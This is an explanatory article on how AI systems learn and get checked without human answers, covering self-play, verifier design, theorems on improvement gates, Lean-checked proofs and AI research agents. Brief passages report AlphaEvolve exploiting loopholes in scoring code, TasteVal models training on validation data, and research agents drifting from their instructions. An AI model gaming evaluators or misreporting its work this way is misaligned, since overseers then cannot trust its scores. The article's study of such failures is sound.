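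Wu and Raghunathan then trained the answering model, starting from one that had already stopped improving under ordinary RLVR. It answered, received comments from the trained verifier, revised, and earned a reward if its final answer was correct. Its accuracy on the *first* attempt, before any comments, rose from 10.7 to 14.7 per cent on the never-solved problems and from 36.7 to 47.7 per cent on the others. The same number of extra steps of ordinary RLVR brought no gain.

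This shows that a plateau under RLVR can come from how the model practises rather than from a limit on what it can learn. It doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, because the original model may have been able to solve some of these problems occasionally. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time will still fail 32 times in a row about 72 per cent of the time.

In another version, the model trained on its own comments, which it hadn't been trained to write, and had no access to reference solutions, directly or through the verifier. Across both sets of problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7 to 29.8 per cent, compared with 31.2 per cent with the trained verifier, so most of the gain didn't depend on reference solutions. After 20 rounds of revision, the gap was wider, with accuracy at 43.3 per cent with the trained verifier and 39.4 per cent without it. Both versions still used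 reference *answers*, because the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct.

### "Verifier-free" rewards that use an answer key

A method called "verifier-free" can still have the same kind of dependence. Setlur and colleagues use the term for copying solutions, but other researchers use it for reinforcement learning without a separate program or model to accept or reject answers. Some such rewards, including those based on majority votes or the model's confidence, work without a reference answer, but many others need one.

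RLPR is an example. The model writes some reasoning, *z*, and the program then measures how probable the reference answer, *y*\*, would be as the next thing the model writes:

$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{i} p(y^*_i \mid x, z, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{i-1})$$

The reward is the average probability the model assigns to the tokens in the reference answer. Suppose the reference answer is "carbon dioxide" and each word is one token. If the model's reasoning leads it to give the two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the reward is 0.85. If worse reasoning leads to 0.2 and 0.6, the reward is 0.4. The model computes the probabilities, but somebody has to supply the reference answer. No program has to decide whether "CO₂" counts as the same answer, so the method can be used on questions whose answers are hard to match by rule.

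Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, list VeriFree, NOVER, JEPO and LaTRO as other methods that combine the model's own signals with reference answers. They argue that such rewards teach a model to reproduce the exact wording of the reference. Their own method adds a bonus when the model's answer is slightly less probable than the reference answer, because they assume that two answers this close in probability probably mean the same thing. They may not, and a model that is unsure whether a gas is carbon dioxide or carbon monoxide could earn the bonus for the wrong one.

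Qwen2.5-7B averaged 37.7 per cent on six reasoning benchmarks before further training. RLVR with a rule-based check raised the average to 48.8, RLPR to 50.0 and DARL to 51.3. An answer key can therefore be about as useful when the model scores answers against it using its own probabilities as when a program compares them. DARL's lead over RLPR is less certain, because nearly all of it comes from the 30 problems in AIME 2024.

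## Can a system improve with no outside information at all?

In self-play, a system learns by competing against itself or by setting itself problems, so it needs no human examples and no answer key. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go this way. It began with random weights and repeated a loop:

1. A neural network takes a position, suggests moves and estimates who will win.
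2. A tree search applies the rules to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays the game to the end against itself, and the rules decide the result.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the result of the game.

The second step is inference-time scaling, and the fourth stores its gains in the weights. AlphaZero used no human games, but human-written rules determined which moves were legal and who won. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) therefore don't count self-play as a closed loop. The definition of checkmate stays fixed as the player changes, so the player can't raise its score by redefining success.

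Absolute Zero, a method that Zhao and others published in 2025, replaces the game with programming. A language model invents tasks about short programs and then tries to solve them. Each task is to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A Python interpreter runs the code to determine the right answer, as the rules of chess determine the winner. The "zero" means that this stage uses no human-made tasks. Unlike AlphaZero, the model had already trained on human text and code. *Test-Time Self-Play* cites a finding that the base model's coverage often limits what such training can gain.

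### Practising for a single problem

*Test-Time Self-Play* applies the idea to one hard programming problem at a time. The researchers freeze the weights of Qwen3-8B and train two small sets of extra weights on top, one for a proposer and one for a solver. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The proposer reads the real problem, along with a few earlier practice problems and the solver's success rates on them. It then writes a program that solves some related task.
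2. It writes a problem statement and test inputs to match the program. The interpreter runs the program on those inputs to get the expected outputs.
3. A filter discards programs that crash, run too long or always give the same output.
4. The solver, which never sees the program, makes eight attempts at each of 48 practice problems, 16 of them new and 32 from earlier steps. An attempt earns 1 if it passes all ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise.
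5. Reinforcement learning updates both sets of extra weights.

If the solver succeeds on a share *s* of its attempts at a practice problem, the proposer's reward is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The proposer receives a reward of 1 for a problem that the solver gets right half the time, 0.25 for one it gets right seven times out of eight, and 0 for one it always or never solves. The proposer therefore learns to write problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the solver.

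In one real problem, the task was to find, for each number in a list, the largest common divisor of any group of *K* numbers from the list that includes it. In the list 4, 6, 8, 9 with *K* = 2, the answer for 4 is 4, a divisor it shares with 8. The practice problems built up to a method for solving this. One was to find the largest integer that divides at least *K* numbers in a list, another was to count how many numbers each divisor divides, and a third combined the two.

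These tests avoid a weakness of CodeT, where the model had to guess the expected outputs. Here the interpreter computes them, so the outputs always match the proposer's program. But nobody checks that the problem statement describes the program correctly. If it doesn't, the tests could reject a good solution.

On 28 competition problems, with no verifier to filter the final answers, the practice raised the share of correct answers by 35 percentage points, more than doubling Qwen3-8B's own average of about 27 per cent. This took a lot of computation, with 19,200 practice attempts for each real problem over 50 training steps, but most of the improvement came within the first ten steps.

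Practice also seems to do more than sharpen the model's existing preferences. The researchers compared it with a form of majority voting that groups programs by their outputs. Voting did slightly better on the ten of 28 problems where the right program was already the most common. Practice did better when the right program ranked second. When it ranked third or lower, voting failed, but practice still produced some correct answers.

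The researchers chose the 28 problems from a set of 131, keeping those that Qwen3-8B solved at least once in 512 attempts but less than 70 per cent of the time. They needed the benchmark's tests to measure these success rates. Practice gained almost nothing on the nine problems where the model's success rate was 10 per cent or lower. Someone with a new problem and no verifier wouldn't know whether it was too hard for practice to help much.

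The method needs no verifier for the real problem, but it does need a Python interpreter, prompts and a filter that people wrote, and a base model that learned to program from human code. The proposer may also drift towards problems that earn it a reward without helping on the real one, and the training loop would not detect this because it never tries the real problem.

### What computation can and can't add

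A general argument suggests that a system cut off from the world can't learn anything new about it. Let *M* be an unknown fact, *D* the data that a system has, and *B* its background knowledge, including whatever its weights contain. If the system computes an output *Y* from *D* and *B* alone, then

$$I(M;Y) \le I(M;D,B)$$

*I* stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. This theorem, the data-processing inequality, holds for every method of processing. If someone tosses a coin in another room, a model with no evidence about the result will still have none after a million tokens of reasoning, even if it is then trained on those tokens.

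But the inequality limits only what a system can learn about facts its data leave open. The rules of chess already determine which positions are winning, but a player who has just learned the rules knows very little of this. With patience, the player can work out that a king and queen can force checkmate against a lone king. The player has gained no information in the inequality's sense, because the rules already implied the result. The result is still new and useful to someone who can't see every consequence of the rules at once.

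Zenil and colleagues make the same point with a search problem. Suppose that one of *n* boxes holds a ball and that a learner owns all the boxes but has time to open only *b* of them. On average, it learns

$$\log_2 n - \frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b)$$

bits about where the ball is. With eight boxes, the location is worth three bits, and opening four boxes yields two of them on average. More time gives the learner more usable information, up to a ceiling that never moves.

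Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to measure knowledge of this kind. They point out that the standard measures give an odd account of AlphaZero. A short program can state the rules of chess and the learning algorithm, so by those measures the trained network contains hardly any information, even though it is large and plays better than any human. The standard measures assume an observer with unlimited time to compute. Finzi and colleagues instead give the observer a time limit, *T*, and look for the program that explains the data *X* most economically within it:

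$$P^\star = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}\Big\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}$$

Here |*P*| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the number of bits still needed to specify the data given the program's predictions. The length of the best program is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures the structure that the observer can learn. The second term measures what still looks random to that observer.

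Suppose a simple simulation generates 1,000 bits. A 20-bit program that treats them as coin tosses leaves all 1,000 unexplained, for a total of 1,020. A 200-bit program that captures recurring patterns leaves 600 unexplained, for a total of 800. If the observer has time to run only these two programs, the second gives the smaller total, so the epiplexity is that program's length, 200 bits. An observer with time to rerun the whole simulation might need only a 50-bit program, which leaves nothing unexplained. The observer with less time has more to learn from the same data, because it has to learn shortcuts.

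In this sense, computation can create information, though not every computation does. A good pseudorandom generator stretches a short key into a long string that looks like noise to any observer with a realistic time limit. Finzi and colleagues prove that such a string has almost no epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a learner absorbs, so a model trained on it would learn next to nothing. Chess games, by contrast, contain patterns that a limited player can learn and reuse. Even when data has high epiplexity, the structure a model learns from it may not help with a particular task.

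### Starting from random weights

Absolute Zero and Test-Time Self-Play both build on a model full of human knowledge. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) removed that advantage by starting with two networks with random weights. One network, the generator, writes programs in a minimal programming language that can in principle express any computation. Each program outputs a string of bytes, and the other network, the learner, trains to predict the next byte.

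The generator needs a reason to write instructive programs. Rewarding it for strings that are hard to predict would fail, because it could simply produce random bytes. Cowsik and colleagues reward it with

$$r = \big|\langle g,\; P\,\Delta\theta\rangle\big|$$

where *g* is the gradient that the string produces in the learner, which gives the direction in which training on it would push the weights. Δθ is the difference between the learner's current weights and those it had halfway through the training so far, and *P* rescales each weight in the way that the training algorithm does. A string that the learner has mastered produces almost no gradient. A random string should produce one that doesn't line up with what the learner has been learning. Both earn little, so the generator moves towards strings that extend the learner's recent progress.

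The researchers then tested the learner on text, images, music, speech and other natural data, without training it on any of them. Its prediction error fell smoothly as they used more computation for self-play. The learner improved much more slowly when they drew programs from a fixed distribution over the same language instead of using a generator that adapted to the learner.

Cowsik and colleagues hypothesize that a model can get better at predicting English without having trained on any because it learns general regularities, such as copying and nesting, that appear in many kinds of data. For example, a model that has learned to copy can predict the end of an unfamiliar name the second time the name appears. The model gets the name from the text and learns only how to copy from self-play, so the experiment doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality.

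People also guided the training, which the phrase "zero data" obscures. They picked the reward after trying several at small scale. They also chose settings such as the learning rate by measuring the learner's error on web text and DNA, which Cowsik and colleagues acknowledge as a limited leak of natural data. Predicting bytes better is also very different from answering questions, so the result is best read as evidence that self-play can teach some transferable structure.

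Evidence from language models is mixed. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes a pretrained model that learned to generate high-epiplexity training text without an external verifier. Training on this text improved scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. But *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) followed Zhao and others' self-play set-up over many rounds and found that the amount of learnable information in the tasks fluctuated widely instead of rising steadily. A model can stop learning from the tasks even when an interpreter ensures that every answer is correct.

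### Training on nothing but one's own output

Suppose now that nothing judges the output. A model with distribution *Q* generates text, and its successor, *R*, trains to imitate that text. Zenil and colleagues write the successor's expected loss as

$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}\big[-\log R(X)\big] = H(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the successor, and the second is zero only when *R* equals *Q*. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy, and any difference is an error that may or may not be useful.

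With limited samples, errors accumulate. If each generation draws *N* samples and adopts their frequencies as its new distribution, the chance that two independent draws differ, a measure of diversity, is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/*N* per generation. With 100 samples, about 37 per cent of the diversity is left after 100 generations, and eventually only one output remains.

Outside data can counteract this. Let α*ₜ* be the weight that generation *t* gives to a correct outside distribution, *P*, with the rest going to the current model:

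$$Q_{t+1} = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_t$$

Each round multiplies the model's remaining error by 1 − α*ₜ*, where α*ₜ* is the outside share in round *t*. This share may fall to zero as long as it falls slowly enough for its sum over all rounds to be infinite. Some accounts of self-training require the share to stay above a fixed minimum, which Zenil and colleagues call too strong a condition.

Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 50 per cent when the true figure is 30 per cent. If the outside share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the 20-point error falls to 2 points after nine rounds and keeps shrinking towards zero. If the shares are the squares of those fractions (1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ...), the error never falls below 10 points. These figures ignore sampling noise. With noise, the error approaches zero only if the number of samples also grows fast enough that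 its product with the outside share increases without limit.

In the model, each generation replaces the last and nothing selects among the outputs. Real training often differs, because developers keep older data, which can prevent the decline, and discard code that fails its tests. The collapse under majority-vote rewards had a different cause, since that training optimized a flawed score instead of merely copying outputs. An AI model with fixed weights doesn't learn from its own answers, so repeated use can't degrade it this way.

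The paper's title makes a broader claim, that self-improvement is "not near" without "symbolic model synthesis". Zenil and colleagues define this as building and testing explicit models such as programs, equations or causal theories, and they accept that a neural network could do it. They also think Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra have moved in that direction. The claim then comes close to saying that a system must test its ideas against something other than itself. That is plausible, but it doesn't particularly limit systems that can run code or experiments.

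### Accounting for outside help

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, uses a different notion of improvement, namely which tasks a system could solve exactly if it had unlimited time. A task, *D*, is a yes-or-no question about every natural number, such as whether the number is prime. *A* stands for the answers that the system can look up from the start, and *E* for any outside help, such as a teacher. The expression *D* ≤ *A* means that some program with access to *A* always finishes and always answers *D* correctly. Lu's resource-accounting theorem covers any self-revising process that runs, from its first step to its final answer, as a computation with access to *A* and *E*. If that process decides *D*, then

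$$D \le A \oplus E$$

where ⊕ means having both. If a program could already compute the help *E* from *A*, then *D* ≤ *A*, and the help was never essential.

The proof treats self-revision as ordinary computation. A single fixed program can simulate the whole process by storing the solver, the evaluator and the part that makes the improvements as data that it updates. This program decides whatever the self-revising system ends up deciding. Adding a finite file, such as a set of trained weights, doesn't enlarge the set of solvable tasks either, because a program could contain a copy of it.

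This means, for example, that a system with only ordinary computation can't revise itself into one that can determine whether any given program will ever stop. But it also puts a beginner's chess program and AlphaZero in the same class, since any computer with enough time and memory could play chess perfectly. Lu states that the theory sets no ceiling on practical improvement, and gives the example of an agent that keeps adding to a table of stored answers. The number of questions it can answer quickly grows without limit, but the agent never leaves its original class.

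Lu's results on teachers are closer to the problems that real systems face. Suppose a teacher has a secret rule that adds up some of the last three binary digits of a number and says "yes" if the total is odd. A learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary, and hears no, yes and yes. Two rules fit these replies: add the last two digits, or use only the first of the three. They give different answers for 1. The learner can't work out which rule is right by thinking longer about the three replies, but it can find out by asking about 1. If it had asked about 1 instead of 6, it could have answered correctly for every number after three questions, with no more help from the teacher.

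The system could do so only because it knew in advance what kind of rule to expect. Lu proves that no general method can extract the necessary guarantee from arbitrary programs, but finite tasks seldom require that much certainty. In one of Lu's experiments, where questions from outside a familiar set were rare, a rule that allowed 2 per cent error let the system stop using the teacher in 91 per cent of trials, and the average error afterwards was about 0.3 per cent. A rule that required certainty let it stop in only 5 per cent of trials on the same kind of question stream.

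Some information can come only from a particular person. If someone privately chooses one of two goals and nothing else reveals the choice, no amount of computation can guarantee that a system picks the right one. One truthful message from that person is enough for the system to then work alone. Lu stresses that the person is needed because they hold the information, and that the theory doesn't show that humans are necessary in general.

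### Why no gate can be perfect

A self-improving system also needs a way to decide which changes to keep. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study a gate, an automatic procedure that compares the current program with a proposed replacement and always stops with a verdict. They prove that no gate can accept every true improvement and reject every other change. This holds even with a very simple score that gives a program 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise.

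Let *p* be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. For any gate, there is a program *q* that follows these instructions:

1. Run the gate on *p* and on this program, *q*.
2. If the gate accepts *q*, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects *q*, output 1.

If the gate accepts *q*, *q* scores 0, so the gate has accepted a change that improves nothing. If the gate rejects *q*, *q* scores 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. The program needs a copy of its own code to give to the gate, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists.

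Several obvious ways around the theorem fail. If a gate that flips coins were wrong at most a third of the time, a slower program could work through every sequence of flips and take the more likely verdict, which would make it a perfect gate. Hiding the gate's code makes *q* harder to find, but *q* still exists. Asking only for one improvement from a list of proposals doesn't help either, because whatever generates the list can use the same trick. The theorem covers only automatic procedures, so it doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person.

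Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, likewise conclude that no program can decide in general whether a change is an improvement. They connect the question to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Moser and colleagues use the same design to show that a gate can still reject every bad change if its proof system is sound, although it misses infinitely many good changes because it can't prove that they are good. Most current systems rely on benchmark performance instead of proof.

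The guarantees hold again when the gate works within limits. Suppose it considers at most *B* proposals, allows a fixed time for generating each one, and counts a program as successful only if it outputs 1 within *T* steps. The gate can then run everything and return the first proposal that beats the current program. It always finishes, and it finds an improvement if the list contains one and every proposal is generated in time. The self-referential program no longer breaks the guarantees. It would have to run the whole search inside itself, which takes more than *T* steps, so it times out and scores 0.

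Coding systems that use a fixed set of tests are in this position. If a task has 500 tests with a ten-second limit on each, a gate can run them all and find out which of two programs passes more. The impossibility proof rules out only a gate that is right about every possible program with no limit on running time, so it doesn't show that a gate like this one will fail or that self-improvement is impossible.

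Passing more tests within the limit may still not be a real improvement. The tests can accept wrong programs, as with the false positives in repeated sampling, and the time limit can also hide a loss. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which each program answers one more task quickly but gives up on another that it used to solve slowly. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

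| Updates accepted | Solved within the limit | Solved, but too slowly | Not solved | Score the gate sees | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every update correctly according to its own score, but the final program solves half as many tasks as the first. This can happen without self-reference or any attempt to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional checks with a longer time limit, which would reveal the lost answers. They leave open how much damage could build up between checks if the proposing system adapts to the schedule.

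## What guides AI systems that do mathematics and research?

Checking work with tests requires someone to write them, which is harder when nobody knows the answer in advance. AI systems now attempt research mathematics, algorithm design and machine-learning experiments. The judge of their work may be a proof checker that rejects every faulty step, a scoring program, another language model, or an expert who reads the result.

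### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. It works like this:

1. Someone writes the theorem's statement in Lean, along with any definitions it needs.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof, usually as a series of commands such as "use induction on *n*".
3. Lean expands the commands into a complete proof that spells out every logical step.
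4. A small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules, and accepts the proof only if every step follows.

Lean's kernel has no learned parts, so a persuasive but wrong argument has no effect on it. Lean lets a writer skip a step with the word "sorry" or add new axioms, but it reports both, so a reader can check for them.

Lean's kernel can't check that a statement means what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone writing this in Lean might state that for every even *n* above 2 there are numbers *p* and *q* with *p* prime and *p* + *q* = *n*, but forget to require that *q* is prime too. The statement is then trivial, because *p* = 2 and *q* = *n* − 2 always work, and Lean will accept the proof. Lean's conventions can also cause mistakes. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in its natural numbers.

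Even careful people often make such mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 statements that people formalised by hand and then reviewed. Later audits by language models found mistakes in 11 of them. For another seven, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. FormalConjectures, a repository of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026.

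AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, used Lean to check proofs both in training and in use. A language model proposed proof steps, a search explored them, and reinforcement learning rewarded the proofs that Lean's kernel accepted. Another model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean for training. Mistranslations did limited harm there, because proving the wrong theorem is still practice at proving. They would have mattered at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, so people translated those problems by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six, one of them after about three days of computation. On the hardest problems, it also generated variants and trained on them, much as Test-Time Self-Play does with programming problems, so the model changed as it worked. Its guidance at the contest came from the organisers' problems,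 the human translations and the kernel's checks.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results came from one fixed procedure and took, on average, as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied that such claims should count as unverified until other people can run the model.

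*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have Lean formalisations. For those, the Lean kernel checks the proof, so a reader can concentrate on the statement and its definitions, which are usually a small fraction of the whole. But a family can contain Lean files without having a formal proof of its main theorem. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a catalogue of the release, lists one family whose Lean files cover only supporting lemmas from four of its nine manuscripts.

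The other 58 per cent have only an argument in ordinary language, and OpenAI warned that some of these could contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements, and withdrew three others the day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of those three and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit by OpenAI with finding the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, credits outside experts.

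Three withdrawals out of 722 can't be used as an error rate, because much of the collection hasn't been independently checked. Sutherland expects that most of the results are correct or fixable but that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs.

Lean can't check whether a theorem is important or new. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field and thought only seven were relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Novelty had already been a problem in August with the smaller release described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The model had formalised every argument in that release in Lean, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers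 without citing them properly.

A formal proof can also differ from the paper it comes with. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued that parts of the written proof don't match the Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the theorem is probably true, but mathematicians reading the paper can't rely on the Lean kernel's check of the code.

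The dispute over a later OpenAI claim, about the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics, is more about what the theorem states. OpenAI gave its 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of five physicists before releasing it. The blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* objects that the committee's assessments mainly check that the Lean code matches the claims in ordinary language. It also denies that the theorem amounts to half of the prize problem, as supporters have claimed. Lean's kernel can't settle that disagreement, which depends on what the prize problem requires.

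It is also unclear who chose some of the 4,000 problems. Several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of them itself, because they were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this, according to Infobae. If the mathematicians are right, the model supplied some of the problems as well as the proofs, though OpenAI still designed the procedure and decided what to publish.

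### Programs that a person's code can score

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for better programs. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats a loop:

1. It picks a promising program from a database of earlier attempts, with a few others as inspiration.
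2. It puts these and their scores into a prompt, and a Gemini model proposes edits.
3. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
4. The program goes into the database, where later prompts can build on it.

The models' weights stay fixed throughout, and what accumulates is the database.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that takes seven multiplications instead of eight. Using it at two levels reduces the count for 4 × 4 matrices to 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers.

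Much of the guidance came from how people set up the problem. Mathematicians already knew that a multiplication method corresponds to writing a certain array of numbers as a sum of simple terms, with one multiplication per term. The evaluator ran each candidate search program from several random starts and scored it on the fewest terms it reached and how often it reached that number. A program that got down to 50 terms scored better than one that stopped at 52, although neither had discovered anything. If the score had only reflected whether a program beat the record, the system would have had no signal until it succeeded. The researchers also rounded the numbers to exact values, so an approximate solution couldn't be accepted as an exact one.

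An evaluator that is less strict can mislead the search. When Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner later used AlphaEvolve on a wide range of mathematical problems, it sometimes exploited numerical inaccuracies in their scoring code instead of solving the problem. They had to find and close these loopholes.

### Proofs in ordinary language

Most research mathematics has neither a formal version nor a numerical score. The First Proof challenge is a set of ten research problems written by experts in the relevant fields. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that solutions to these problems are hard to verify without expert review.

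Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia replaces the formal checker with a language model. One part writes a proof, a second looks for flaws and a third revises, and the cycle repeats until the second part accepts the proof or the agent gives up. In early 2026, Feng and others ran it on 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Experts graded 200 of the answers that passed the agent's own check and judged 137 of them (68.5 per cent) fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The remaining 50 solved the wrong problem, which can also happen when a problem is mistranslated for a formal checker.

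If a checker lets through that many wrong answers, experts spend most of their time reading them. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, treat this reading time as the cost to minimise. They accept that the checker will make mistakes, limit how often it may reject a valid proof, and then try to reject as many invalid ones as possible. The number of proofs an expert reads for each valid one is one divided by the earlier formula for the accuracy of answers that pass an imperfect verifier:

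$$1 + \frac{(1-p)\,f}{p\,t}$$

As before, *p* is the share of candidates that are valid, *t* is the share of valid candidates that pass, and *f* is the share of invalid candidates that pass.

Their method, OSVerify, builds on an observation that Tyen and colleagues also made, that models have trouble finding errors. Judging a particular suspected error should be easier:

1. A model splits the proof in two, then splits the parts again.
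2. It looks for errors in the whole proof and in each part, always with the full text in view, and explains how each suspected error could invalidate the proof.
3. A second stage judges each suspected error 16 times. Each time, it decides whether the error is imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the proof.
4. The proof's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any one suspected error received. If the score reaches a threshold, the program rejects the proof.

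The second stage, like the meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2, judges criticisms of proofs instead of the proofs themselves. The table gives the percentage of invalid proofs that each method rejected when it was allowed to reject at most 5 per cent of valid ones. The model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Voting means asking it to judge the whole proof 16 times.

| Test | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained second stage |
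|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university contest problems) | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
| Hard2Verify (contest problems) | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 |

If one research proof in 20 is valid, then at these rates an expert would read about 13.8 proofs to find a valid one with the voting method, 9.4 with OSVerify and 8.5 with the trained version. That saving is useful, but most of the proofs the expert reads would still be wrong.

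OSVerify checks proofs without a reference solution, but its developers used outside answers in two other places. They chose each threshold using proofs already known to be valid, and did so on the test set itself, which inflates the results of every method that has a threshold. They also trained the second stage on labels from a copy of the model that had access to reference answers.

When run with stronger models, OSVerify has found errors that earlier checks missed. Nie and colleagues ran it on 11 OpenAI preprints, and it found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held after revision. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof of a conjecture about two mathematical bases, which GPT-6 Pro drafted and OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed. OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro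 repaired it, three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found a second error that invalidated the proof. These cases show that OSVerify can catch subtle mistakes, but not how often it raises false alarms on research papers or how many errors it misses in them.

OSVerify also supplied the verdicts in a system that solved three open problems related to the Langlands programme, a set of conjectures that connects number theory with other fields. The system did not use a proof checker. People posed the problems, and experts confirmed the proofs afterwards.

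### Research without a proof or a score

A machine-learning paper needs a question worth asking, an experiment that helps answer it, and a conclusion that the results support. No program can check these the way a proof assistant's kernel checks a proof. In July 2026, Kirgis and others gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering and wrote up their results. The researchers who had worked on the original questions then reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both.

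The agents misjudged the standard for a publishable paper, used their resources badly and drifted from their instructions. They responded unimaginatively to shortcomings in a research design and were poor at abandoning approaches that weren't working. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Two questions are a small sample, and people who have already answered a question their own way may judge a different answer harshly, but the failures have little to do with writing code.

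*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) suggests a much higher level of ability. Jaffe and Sherburn set eight machine-learning tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model, and wrote the scoring code for each. The model under test decides which experiments to run but never writes code. It describes each experiment to a second agent, always Opus 4.8, which runs it on a single H100 processor and reports back. The model sees its score on validation data, and a separate test set determines the final result. Each attempt gets 40 hours of processor time.

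The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is 2 if the model needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the best human expert 40. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and compared models with the best expert attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for the experts. More thinking between experiments may help. When a harness kept Opus 5.0 from going idle until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no effect.

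To keep the scores valid, another model also audited every attempt for cheating, and the researchers confirmed each case by hand. The most common violation was training on the validation data. None of the final submissions from the strongest models broke the rules.

### How much does a clear score explain?

Both studies tested Opus 4.8. Its multiplier on TasteVal was 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78), roughly level with the best experts, but researchers rejected both of the papers it wrote in the study by Kirgis and others. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the tasks, the set-up or the way people judged the work.

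Jaffe and Sherburn tested one possible explanation directly. They rewrote four of the tasks to withhold the scoring rule, the validation data and all scores from the model, telling it only that a hidden score existed.

| Model | Multiplier with the score visible | Multiplier with the score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
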